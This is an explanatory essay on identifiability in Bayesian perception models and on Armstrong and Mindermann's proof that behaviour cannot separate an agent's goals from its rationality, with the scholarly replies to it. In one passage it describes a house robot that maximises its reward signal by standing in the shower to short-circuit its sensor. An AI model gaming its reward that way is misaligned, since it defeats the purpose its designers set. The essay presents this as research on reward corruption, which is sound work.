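Psychologists face the same problem when they study how people judge durations, angles, speeds or distances. Their standard Bayesian model of perception has three components. The prior is how likely the person thinks each stimulus is before sensing anything. The likelihood is how probable a sensory measurement would be for each stimulus. The loss function is how bad each answer is for each true stimulus. The person combines the prior and likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each stimulus given the measurement, and chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss.

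For a measurement $x$, that answer is the $\hat s$ that minimises

$$\sum_s \text{prior}(s) \times \text{likelihood}(x \mid s) \times \text{loss}(s, \hat s).$$

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that multiplying these three components by functions $\varphi_1(s)$, $\varphi_2(s)$ and $\varphi_3(s)$ leaves the answer unchanged, provided that the product of the three functions is the same for every stimulus. This rescaling involves three factors rather than the two in the wife's case.

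Suppose a person has to reproduce the time between two flashes, which is always either 600 or 800 milliseconds, and pays a cost proportional to the square of the error. On one trial the person answers 750. The best answer under squared error is a weighted average of the possible stimuli, so 750 means that the person gives 800 three times the weight of 600. At least three explanations are available:

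| Explanation | Prior, long to short | Likelihood, long to short | Cost of an error, long to short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long intervals are more common | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The measurement suggests a long interval | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Errors about long intervals matter more | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The likelihood is more constrained than this suggests. It has to describe a real source of noise, so for each stimulus the probabilities of all possible measurements must add up to 1. Multiplying them all by 3 would break that rule. So the middle explanation can work for one measurement, but it cannot favour long intervals by the same factor for every measurement. No similar constraint distinguishes the prior from the loss, so an experimenter can move any amount of weight from one to the other and fit the answers to every measurement equally well.

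Many researchers want to know which explanation is right. Acerbi and colleagues describe a strong interpretation of the Bayesian model, in which the brain represents priors, likelihoods and loss functions separately and reuses them across tasks. If this is true, a prior measured in one experiment should help predict behavior in another, unless the measurement was distorted by the first experiment's loss function.

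They list several ways to restrict the components. A theory of sensory noise can determine the form of the likelihood. An experimenter can pay people according to their errors and assume they adopt the payment rule as their loss function. Separate measurements, or extra conditions in the same experiment, can also help. Their own model assumes that the loss depends only on the difference between the answer and the stimulus, measured on an internal scale. This rules out the third explanation in the table, because errors about long intervals can no longer matter more than equal errors about short ones. State-independent utility places a similar restriction on models of betting.

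Even with such restrictions, a particular experiment may fail to separate the components, so Acerbi and colleagues developed a way to check before running it. They simulate a plausible person and calculate how much every other candidate's responses would differ from that person's on the planned trials. Candidates whose responses hardly differ are practically impossible to distinguish with that design. They applied this method to an interval task with durations between 494 and 847 milliseconds. In the baseline design, the estimates of sensory noise and of noise in the hand movement traded off against each other and both missed the true values, as one might expect, since either kind of noise makes responses more variable. But in a second application, to the perception of speed, the recovered priors and noise were fairly robust.

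### Can a Bayesian model explain anything?

According to the course text *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, the psychologists Jones and Love (2011) and Bowers and Davis (2012) objected that a Bayesian model with sufficiently free priors and likelihoods can explain almost any pattern of behaviour after the fact.

Any rule for answering, however foolish, can be rational under some belief. Suppose a person responds to each sensory measurement $x$ with the answer $g(x)$, and believes that a measurement of $x$ can only come from a stimulus of size $g(x)$. Their posterior then puts all its weight on $g(x)$, so $g(x)$ is the best answer for any loss function that is lowest when there is no error. For example, someone who always answers "one second" is rational if they are certain that every interval lasts one second. So is someone who gives shorter answers the longer the interval feels, if they are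 certain that long intervals feel short.

The construction works because it lets people be completely wrong about their own senses. If we assume that they know how noisy their measurements are, data can refute the model. For example, with Gaussian noise (the ordinary bell curve) of constant size and a squared-error loss, the best answer always rises with the measurement, whatever the prior, so answers that fell as the measurement rose would refute the model. The charge against Bayesian models is therefore stronger the more components the modeller leaves free. The assumption that people know their own noise resembles the economists' assumption of rational expectations, and it can be false. The model of Acerbi and colleagues allows the likelihood a person believes in to differ from the true one.

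A related problem arises when people do worse than an ideal Bayesian would, because someone who calculates perfectly from a wrong prior can give the same poor answers as someone who calculates badly from the right one. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (2014) describes how hard it is to separate limits in the calculation from failures to learn or remember the right prior.

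The course text accepts that the criticism is fair when researchers fit Bayesian models purely as descriptions, without asking whether the data arose the way the model assumes. It recommends better procedure, such as checking whether the assumed priors generate plausible data and whether the fitting method is well calibrated on simulated data. These checks are useful, but a model can pass them while its prior and loss remain confounded. For example, a fitting method is still well calibrated if it returns a very wide range of possible priors because the data can't narrow it.

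### Changing the prior and the cost together

Even if two combinations of prior and cost call for the same behaviour, people may represent the prior and the cost separately. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) set out to test whether they do in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. The Bayesian view is that people build internal models of what tends to happen and what errors cost, then combine the two. The rival view is that they find good responses by trial and error, without such models. After enough practice, both kinds of learner may behave in the same way.

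Sohn and Jazayeri therefore tested whether people are sensitive to a switch from one pair of prior and cost to another that has the same optimal policy. They call such pairs metamers, after the term in colour science for lights that look identical but have different spectra.

In the two-interval task, changing the prior and the costs together can show whether a person has learned only a response or has separate models of the prior and the costs. At first, long intervals are three times as common as short ones and all errors cost the same, so a person who has learned the task answers 750 to an ambiguous measurement. Then the experimenter makes both intervals equally common and triples the cost of errors about long ones, which leaves the best answer at 750. Someone who learned the response by trial and error has no reason to change it, but someone with separate models has to revise both, and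 their answers will drift away from 750 unless they revise both at the same pace. If they update the prior first, they will answer 700 for a while, and if they update the cost first, they will answer 780.

Sohn and Jazayeri tested two tasks that Bayesian theory had seemed to explain. They found evidence of explicit models of priors and costs in interval timing but not in visuomotor rotation, where people learn to aim correctly after the experimenter rotates what they see relative to how their hand moves. The Bayesian account's success in visuomotor rotation was therefore poor evidence that people had the priors and costs it described. The negative result is harder to interpret, because people who revised both models very quickly, or exactly in step, would also show no drift.

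### What different levels of noise add

The preprint *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2025) disputes the pessimism of earlier work. It reports that, under broad conditions, experimenters can in principle recover the components of a Bayesian model from behaviour, though they will often need data from several noise levels. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) state such conditions exactly in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*.

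They consider a stimulus $\theta$ that varies along one dimension, such as the angle of a bar. The nervous system converts it into a measurement

$$m = F(\theta) + \text{noise},$$

where $F$ is a smooth one-to-one function, the encoding, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Where $F$ is steep, the person can distinguish similar stimuli more easily. The Fisher information $J(\theta) = F'(\theta)^2/\sigma^2$ measures this precision. The prior and the slope of $F$ can have any shape, provided that they are positive everywhere and five times continuously differentiable. The loss is a power $p$ of the size of the error, with $p$ drawn from a finite list of candidates (0, 1 and even numbers). A person with $p = 2$ answers with the mean of the posterior and one with $p = 1$ with its median, while $p = 0$ stands for answering with the single most probable value. The theorems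 also require that the noise be small and that the experimenter know the full distribution of responses to every stimulus.

The encoding is the easiest part to recover, and one noise level is enough. Show the person two nearby stimuli, $\theta$ and $\theta + h$, many times, and find the probability that the response to the second is the larger. If there is no noise in the movement, then up to a tiny error

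$$\frac{F'(\theta)}{\sigma} = \sqrt{4\pi}\; \frac{d}{dh} P\left[\hat\theta(\theta + h) > \hat\theta(\theta)\right] \quad \text{at } h = 0.$$

A larger measurement leads to a larger answer under any prior and loss, so the prior and loss affect how far apart two answers are but not which is larger.

If the experimenter also knows the loss function, a single noise level determines the prior as well, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The information is in the bias, the difference between the average answer and the true stimulus. For squared error it is approximately

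$$\text{Bias}(\theta) = \frac{1}{J(\theta)} \left(\log \text{prior}(\theta)\right)' + \left(\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\right)'.$$

The first term biases answers towards stimuli the person expects, and the second towards stimuli the person perceives less precisely. Once the experimenter knows $J$, only the slope of the log prior remains unknown.

When the loss function is unknown, one small noise level is no longer enough. A person with one prior and exponent $p_1$ is indistinguishable from a person with exponent $p_2$ and the prior

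$$\text{prior}_2(\theta) \propto \text{prior}_1(\theta) \times J(\theta)^{(p_2 - p_1)/4},$$

where −1 takes the place of 0 in the formula for someone who answers with the most probable value. People perceive vertical and horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones. Suppose $J$ is four times as high for them, and that a person has a squared-error loss and expects all angles equally. An experimenter who assumed a different loss would infer a different prior from the same answers:

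| Assumed loss | Inferred prior for vertical and horizontal lines, relative to slanted ones |
|---|---|
| Most probable value ($p = 0$) | 0.35 |
| Absolute error ($p = 1$) | 0.71 |
| Squared error ($p = 2$) | 1 |
| Fourth power ($p = 4$) | 2 |
| Eighth power ($p = 8$) | 8 |

This is because precision is uneven. If a measurement indicates a line near vertical, the range of stimuli that could have produced it extends further on the slanted side, where perception is less precise. A loss that penalises large errors heavily shifts the answer towards this long tail, and a prior that favours vertical lines shifts it back. If precision were the same everywhere, there would be no long tail, and the experimenter could identify the prior without knowing the loss. Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials from someone with uneven precision and a uniform prior, and the fit did not identify the true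 exponent.

Their main theorem concerns two noise levels, which an experimenter might produce by showing the stimulus for longer or shorter times. The experimenter need not know either level, only that both are small and that they differ. The encoding must be the same at both. For every model outside a set of volume zero, the responses then determine the encoding and the prior, with errors proportional to the square of the larger noise level. Once the noise is small enough, the responses also determine the exponent exactly. Symmetric noise in the movement and occasional random guesses do not change this result.

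A second noise level helps separate the models because they differ in small corrections that the formula for the bias leaves out, and these grow at different rates as noise increases. Both terms in the formula itself are proportional to $\sigma^2$, so to a first approximation more noise only rescales the bias curve. Separating the models still takes good data. In simulations, 40,000 trials at a single noise level were sometimes too few to find the loss function, and going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

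Hahn and colleagues found the same pattern in an existing experiment in which people reproduced the angle of striped patches after seeing them for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5, but the difference could exceed 20 when the 2,000 trials were split between two very different exposure times. Across all 9,936 trials, which covered five exposure times, a high exponent such as 8 fit better than the squared error that many researchers assume. The inferred prior was close to uniform, like the distribution of angles in the experiment.

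Tasks that ask people which of two stimuli is larger are somewhat more demanding. Hahn and colleagues show that three noise levels are enough if the person perceives both stimuli noisily, and two are enough if one stimulus is practically free of noise. Wei and Hahn (2024) also studied these tasks in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*.

A person who reaches short of a target may expect targets to be nearer than they are, or may be saving effort. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, find that priors and effort costs are confounded in this way and that data at several levels of perceptual uncertainty can separate them. They also find that a quadratic cost never gave the best fit.

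### The exceptions

The set of unidentifiable models has volume zero, but it includes a standard model of how people judge magnitudes. This model combines Weber's law (the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus) with a lognormal prior (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

A few lines of algebra show what goes wrong. On the logarithmic scale, let the prior have centre $c$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let the measurement $x$ have noise variance $\sigma^2$. A person who minimises absolute error gives the answer whose logarithm is

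$$w x + (1 - w)\, c, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

A person who minimises squared error adds half the posterior variance to this. The posterior variance is $(1 - w)\tau^2$, so the logarithm of the answer becomes

$$w x + (1 - w)\left(c + \tau^2/2\right).$$

Someone who minimises absolute error would give exactly the same answers if their prior were centred on $c + \tau^2/2$. The noise affects only $w$, not the shift in the prior, so the two people's answers match at every noise level. With $\tau = 0.2$, someone who minimises squared error with a prior centred on 700 milliseconds gives the same answers as someone who minimises absolute error with a prior centred on 714, and as someone who picks the most probable value with a prior centred on 743.

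Hahn and colleagues fitted models to an experiment on time intervals and found that all the loss functions they tried fitted almost equally well. Simulating the experiment with four noise levels did not make the loss function identifiable. They suggest first training people on a different distribution of intervals, for example one with two peaks. In a simulation, this made the loss function identifiable only when combined with several noise levels, and nobody has yet tried it on people.

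Exceptions may be more common in nervous systems than in a random draw of models. The volume-zero result relies on drawing the prior and the encoding independently, but in nervous systems the two may be related. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, which Hahn and colleagues' analysis of the angle data supports, the encoding adapts to how often different stimuli occur. The exceptional models are those in which the prior and the encoding satisfy a particular equation, and a process that tunes one to the other could conceivably produce such a model. This evidently did not happen in the angle experiment, perhaps because the encoding followed the long-run statistics of the visual world while the prior followed those of the experiment.

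The theorems also assume that people are Bayesian and that the loss from an error depends only on its size. Without the second assumption, the rescaling that Acerbi and colleagues described is possible again. If errors about some stimuli matter more, a person minimises the expected value of a weight $w(\theta)$ times the loss. This gives the same answers as an unweighted loss with the prior multiplied by $w(\theta)$, however noisy the measurements are, so varying the noise can't distinguish the two. Suppose one pilot thinks short distances are three times as common as long ones and minds misjudging either equally, while another thinks they are equally common but minds misjudging short ones three times as much. Both pilots will make the same estimates in clear air and in fog.

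## Inferring goals and rationality together

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals and beliefs into choices. The softmax agent, the bettor who maximises expected utility and the Bayesian judge of angles all follow rules the modeller chose in advance. But people procrastinate, forget things and eat whatever is in front of them. These errors are systematic, so an observer who treats them as random noise will mistake a repeated error for a preference. The obvious remedy is to infer the person's rationality from the data along with their goals.

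Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's choices alone cannot determine both its goals and its rationality. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help, though one step of this argument is a conjecture.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function $r$ and a planner $P$, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function. Other planners might look only one step ahead, or give too much weight to the first number they hear. All of the agent's biases and limitations belong to the planner. A pair $(P, r)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if

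$$P(r) = \pi.$$

The observer knows the environment and the entire policy $\pi$, so it has no behaviour left to predict and only has to split $\pi$ into its two parts. A simplifying assumption is that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, but a state can include the agent's whole history.

The policy places no restriction on the reward function, because for any $r$ and any $\pi$, a planner $P$ that returns $\pi$ for every reward function satisfies $P(r) = \pi$. The policy rules out only those planners that could not produce it from any reward function. For example, someone who sometimes orders the second dish on the menu can't have a planner that always picks the first.

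Watching an agent in enough environments removes Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity. It does not remove the ambiguity between goals and rationality, because a record of what someone does in a thousand environments is just a longer policy, and the same proof applies to it.

### Five explanations of lunch

Suppose someone eats soup at home, where the cake is in a cupboard, and cake in the canteen, where it is at eye level. A natural explanation is that they prefer soup but tend to take whatever is at eye level. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that would fit equally well:

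- The planner ignores its reward function and returns the observed policy. The reward is zero for everything.
- The planner is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner is anti-greedy and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

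One can also negate the natural explanation. For any planner $P$, define a planner $-P$ that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what $P$ would do. Two reversals cancel out, so

$$(-P)(-r) = P(r) = \pi.$$

Negating the natural explanation gives a person who prefers cake. At home they choose against this preference, and in the canteen they get cake only because they are biased toward things at eye level.

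An assistant that wanted to bring this person the best lunch would do something different under each explanation:

| Explanation | Soup's reward minus cake's, at home | Soup's reward minus cake's, in the canteen | Best lunch to bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup, takes what is at eye level | 1 | 1 | Soup in both places |
| The same, with both parts negated | −1 | −1 | Cake in both places |
| Ignores the reward function | 0 | 0 | Anything |
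| Greedy | 1 | −1 | Soup at home, cake in the canteen |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 1 | Cake at home, soup in the canteen |

The greedy pair's reward function is derived from the agent's policy, like the log-policy reward, which fits any softmax agent by encoding how often it takes each action. The pair's planner looks only one step ahead, but a perfectly rational planner with the same reward function would behave identically, because following the policy earns the maximum reward at every step. An observer can therefore always describe a person as fully rational, even if their life seems to be going badly.

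Even knowing exactly how an agent works is not enough to determine what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again. This description of the agent is complete, yet three readings fit it. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or it may be rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing.

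An observer who assumes something about the planner can learn something about the goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning and assumes only that it has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. In general, the observer can then learn only the agent's preferred action in each state, as with exactly optimal actions. If the learner instead follows the softmax rule, the observer can also estimate the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state. Neither assumption suits the person in the canteen. The no-regret assumption excludes lasting weaknesses, so an observer who relied on it would conclude that the person prefers cake there. Following the softmax rule exactly requires knowing the value of every action, which people cannot do.

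### What the ambiguity can cost

An assistant that does not know the reward function can still look for a plan that limits the damage if it guesses wrong. The usual measure of the damage is regret, the difference between what the best plan would have earned and what the assistant's plan earns. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any plan can earn under $r$, and let $v$ be the total for the assistant's plan. The regret is $M - v$ if the reward function is $r$. If it is $-r$, the best possible total is $-m$ and the plan earns $-v$, so the regret is $v - m$. These two add up to

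$$(M - v) + (v - m) = M - m,$$

whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is half of $M - m$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the regret of the worst possible plan under $r$, choosing the $r$ for which it is largest gives

$$\max_{r} \text{Regret}(\text{plan}, r) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\text{plan}',\, r} \text{Regret}(\text{plan}', r).$$

For any plan, some compatible reward function makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst case. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because $r$ and $-r$ are both compatible with everything the assistant will see.

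For example, suppose the assistant brings ten meals and the reward for each is between −1 and 1. If soup is worth 1 and cake −1, ten bowls of soup earn 10 and ten slices of cake earn −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. An assistant that always brings soup has no regret if these are the true rewards and a regret of 20 if they are reversed. One that tosses a coin before each meal has an expected regret of 10 in either case, and no strategy can guarantee less.

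The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for robots whose reward signals may be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If the robot knows nothing about how its signals go wrong, it can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. An unknown planner makes it hard to infer goals from behaviour, just as an unknown fault makes it hard to infer the true reward from the signal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a plan loses. In its simplest example, the reward is in one of two states, and no policy does better than alternating between them, which loses half the value.

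These are worst cases. An assistant that always brings soup may well be right. The bound also no longer applies if the observer has good reason to rule out the opposite of each plausible reward function.

### Preferring the shortest explanation

A Bayesian observer would give some reward functions more weight than others. To calculate how well $r$ explains the policy, this observer has to add up over all the planners that might be at work:

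$$\Pr(\pi \mid r) = \sum_P \Pr(\pi \mid r, P)\,\Pr(P).$$

The sum is undefined without a prior over planners. One general-purpose way to choose a prior is Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses. It works well on many problems that seem just as underdetermined. For example, infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, but someone who prefers short rules will expect the next number to be 10.

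Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The description length $K(x)$ is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs $x$. A million zeros have a short description, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't.

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because adding an instruction to apply $P$ to $r$ turns any program that outputs the pair into a program for $\pi$. The degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the policy. Given a program for $\pi$, a few more lines define a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever its input and pair it with a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, the extra lines are a loop that finds the action with the highest reward and a reward function that checks whether an action is the one $\pi$ would take.

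Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy takes a billion bits, and each of these additions takes at most 500. Every compatible pair then takes at least a billion bits minus 500, and each degenerate pair takes at most a billion plus 500. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 1,000 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The general result depends on the language, since in a contrived one even a minus sign could take a million bits to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if turning any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or negating both its parts, adds at most $c$ bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest compatible pair, because each can be made by converting that pair. They also prove that negating both parts of any compatible pair changes its length by at most $c$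 bits, so the true goals and their exact opposite have explanations of similar length. The claim that ordinary programming languages are $c$-reasonable for some small $c$ is informal, but it is hard to doubt because the operations are so basic.

Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. A planner that ignores its reward function takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it runs the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that avoids this by finding the policy in the reward function's code and running it only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, since one can use the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest. In a note on Armstrong's post, an editor cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov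 complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other ways of penalising complexity, though the editor expected those to fail too.

### How much a few bits matter

Two explanations of similar length can still have very different probabilities. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. The size of $c$ therefore matters. In the public NIPS 2018 reviews of the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer objected that the constant could be large. The number of pairs within a given margin of the shortest grows exponentially with the margin, so being among the simplest may mean little. The published version does not give a value for $c$.

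These few bits don't reliably separate a person's goals from their opposite. The negated pair has two extra minus signs, but which pair is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. For example, engineers often design controllers to minimise a cost function. In a language built around minimising, the shortest description of a heating controller is a planner that minimises a function, paired with a function that measures the distance from the target temperature. If we read that function as a reward, the controller is rewarded for being at the wrong temperature and does its best to avoid the reward.

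One can make any pair the simplest by choosing a language in which its program is the single character "0". Doing this for the right pair would require already knowing which pair is right. The choice of language matters less in ordinary prediction, because data eventually eliminate hypotheses that make wrong predictions, however short they are. Compatible pairs all make the same predictions, so no amount of data will correct a bad choice of language.

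### Is the reasonable explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for short explanations would count against the right answer. They state this as a conjecture because they define a reasonable pair as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and formally defining those judgements would come close to solving the whole problem.

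Their main argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair must specify exactly how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, anyone who has the pair can calculate how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is trivial to describe. It is zero everywhere for the first two, and the anti-greedy planner makes the same error at every step. Armstrong later condensed the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* to the claim that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

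Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Choosing one reasonable pair would therefore take extra information about whose judgement to follow and when to ask them. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann note, as an indication though not proof, that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive someone's goals from their behaviour.

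Armstrong's *toy model of preference bias and extra information* makes the first argument concrete. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction that gives them a reason to bid exactly what they think it is worth. Before each bid the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0, and describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The bids are:

| Number mentioned | Milk chocolate ("sweet") | Dark chocolate ("sour") |
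|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The number moves each bid by €10. This could be an anchoring bias, or the bidder could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The higher bids on milk chocolate have three possible explanations. The bidder may value milk at €40 and dark at €30. They may have the opposite tastes, but let the pleasant associations of "sweet" and the unpleasant ones of "sour" bias their bids by €10. Or the descriptions may change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Together these make six combinations, and choosing between them takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not contain.

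More experiments may not settle whether the bidder is prone to anchoring or enjoys matching the number the auctioneer mentions. If the bidder could choose that number, someone who enjoys matching it might choose 0, so as to enjoy bidding low, while someone who knows they are prone to anchoring might choose the price they already had in mind. But an observer could still call a bidder who chose that price fully rational by adding a reward for choosing it. This added reward looks contrived, and Armstrong accepts that it seems more complicated than an anchoring bias. He argues that it seems so only because people already assume a good deal about each other, for example that everyone wants more money and is fairly good at getting it.

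That answer is not fully convincing, because every extra reward of this kind lengthens the explanation. The stronger reply is that an observer who believes in full rationality can use a single reward for doing whatever the policy does. This reward covers every experiment, and its description is only slightly longer than the policy's. The question is then whether the shortest program for the policy is shorter than the description of the reasonable pair.

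### Kokotajlo's reply

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain a reasonable planner and a reasonable reward function, and work by applying the planner to the reward function. In that case, a degenerate pair built from that program would include all of it plus a wrapper, so it would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. Both of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems would still hold, but the shortest explanation would be the right one.

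None of the arguments for the conjecture rules this out. The reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is the policy, because it comes from a human brain. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does any particular way of generating the policy. No one has found a complete theory of physics either, but few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to physics.

Kokotajlo extends the comparison with physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions. The universe could have started empty, under a law that lists everything that will ever happen, or the initial conditions could list every event and the laws could do nothing. If short degenerate explanations discredit Occam's razor for preferences, they should discredit it for physics too.

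Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, and that unlimited data would let them do so. An observer who knows someone's complete policy knows what they would do in every situation, but still has to work out what they want. Degenerate explanations are therefore more troublesome for preferences than for physics. If two theories of physics disagree about the result of an experiment, someone can in principle run it, but compatible pairs agree about every experiment. A physicist can also ignore a theory that differs from another only by a double negation, whereas an assistant that ignores the negated pair may be doing the opposite of what the person wants.

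But this does not refute Kokotajlo's main point, which is about the length of the reasonable pair. Armstrong argued that anyone who has the reasonable pair can calculate both the policy and the biases, so the pair must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. It is therefore longer than the policy, unless there is a simple way to get the biases from the policy. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function, the biases take almost no extra space. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but took the fact that nobody had found a simple method as evidence against it.

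Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, and whether it holds probably depends on the agent. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be described briefly as a search procedure with the goal of winning, while a list of its moves in every position would be enormous, so the reasonable pair may well be the shortest. But no designer separated goals from planning in the human brain. Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor would prove insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a person would probably have many components, and it would be unclear which of them count as goals.

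Even when the reasonable pair has the shortest description, its negation is at most $c$ bits longer, and the negation may be the shorter of the two in another language. The chess program's short description contains a rule for evaluating positions, but a simplicity prior does not determine whether the program seeks the positions that the rule scores highly or tries to avoid them and does so very badly.

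### Adding a requirement of competence

Another way to use simplicity is to require a goal to explain something difficult about the behaviour. A goal then counts only if the agent achieves it well and any policy that achieves it equally well is much more complex than the goal, where complexity includes the amount of computation required. For a program that plays chess well, winning at chess passes this test because the goal is short and playing well is hard. Losing at chess fails because the program is bad at it. A reward for doing whatever the program's policy does fails because it is as complex as the policy, and a reward of zero fails because even the simplest policy achieves it.

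This removes all three degenerate pairs and the negated one, but only by assuming that the agent is competent. Under that assumption, we would infer that someone who reliably fails to save for retirement doesn't want to save. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational or which goals are likely, and no observation of behaviour can supply them. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some normative assumptions.

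In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader proposed that a few obvious facts would be enough. The reader had picked up a knife one morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed to rule out the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want. But an anti-rational person who wanted to be stabbed would also have made the sandwich. The example is persuasive because everyone already assumes that people don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a few such assumptions would eliminate the degenerate pairs, but he expected many other bad explanations to survive, so people would have to keep adding information until they had described the right goals by hand. The reader thought that ordinary statistical methods with a few sensible constraints might be good enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* does not settle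 this disagreement, because it concerns the case with no such constraints. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is not enough and proposes learning how goals lead to behaviour from cases in which the goals are known.

### Taking the agent's origins into account

A planner and a reward function are mathematical abstractions, whereas a person is a physical object with a history. In a comment that Armstrong quotes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, the reader Veedrac objected that adding two minus signs to a formula is easy, but that nobody had shown that a physical person who incompetently pursues bad outcomes is at least as simple as one who competently pursues good ones. Perhaps a simplicity prior should apply to the whole world that produced the person.

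Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a further physical fact about someone, and that evolution has given people an instinct for adopting the same interpretation. To people with this instinct, "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, though it is far more complex if anger has to be defined. An outside observer without the instinct could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational.

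Veedrac was not persuaded and compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can rise or fall with heat, and neither kind is much simpler than the other, yet some things really are hotter than others. On this view, the minus signs show only that the notation is arbitrary. Whether there are facts about preferences, as there are about heat, is a separate philosophical question. The comparison doesn't answer the simplicity argument, because it gives the observer no way to measure preferences. The same atoms, genes and upbringing produce the person under either interpretation, so a prior over physical histories favours neither unless something connects the history to the goals.

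Evolution might provide that connection. Another reader of Armstrong's post suggested asking how the switch in the example with the buttons affects the agent's evolutionary fitness. If pressing the switch makes the agent less fit, it has probably damaged the agent, and the agent's earlier behaviour is the better guide to its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, in which biases are efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. This could provide a prior over planners that makes a thoroughly anti-rational planner very unlikely, because an agent with such a planner would not have survived. They consider this extremely difficult to do in practice. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match reproductive fitness, which they are sure is false. For example, an observer who relied on that standard would class a couple's use of contraception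 as a mistake.

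## Predicting an agent in conditions not yet observed

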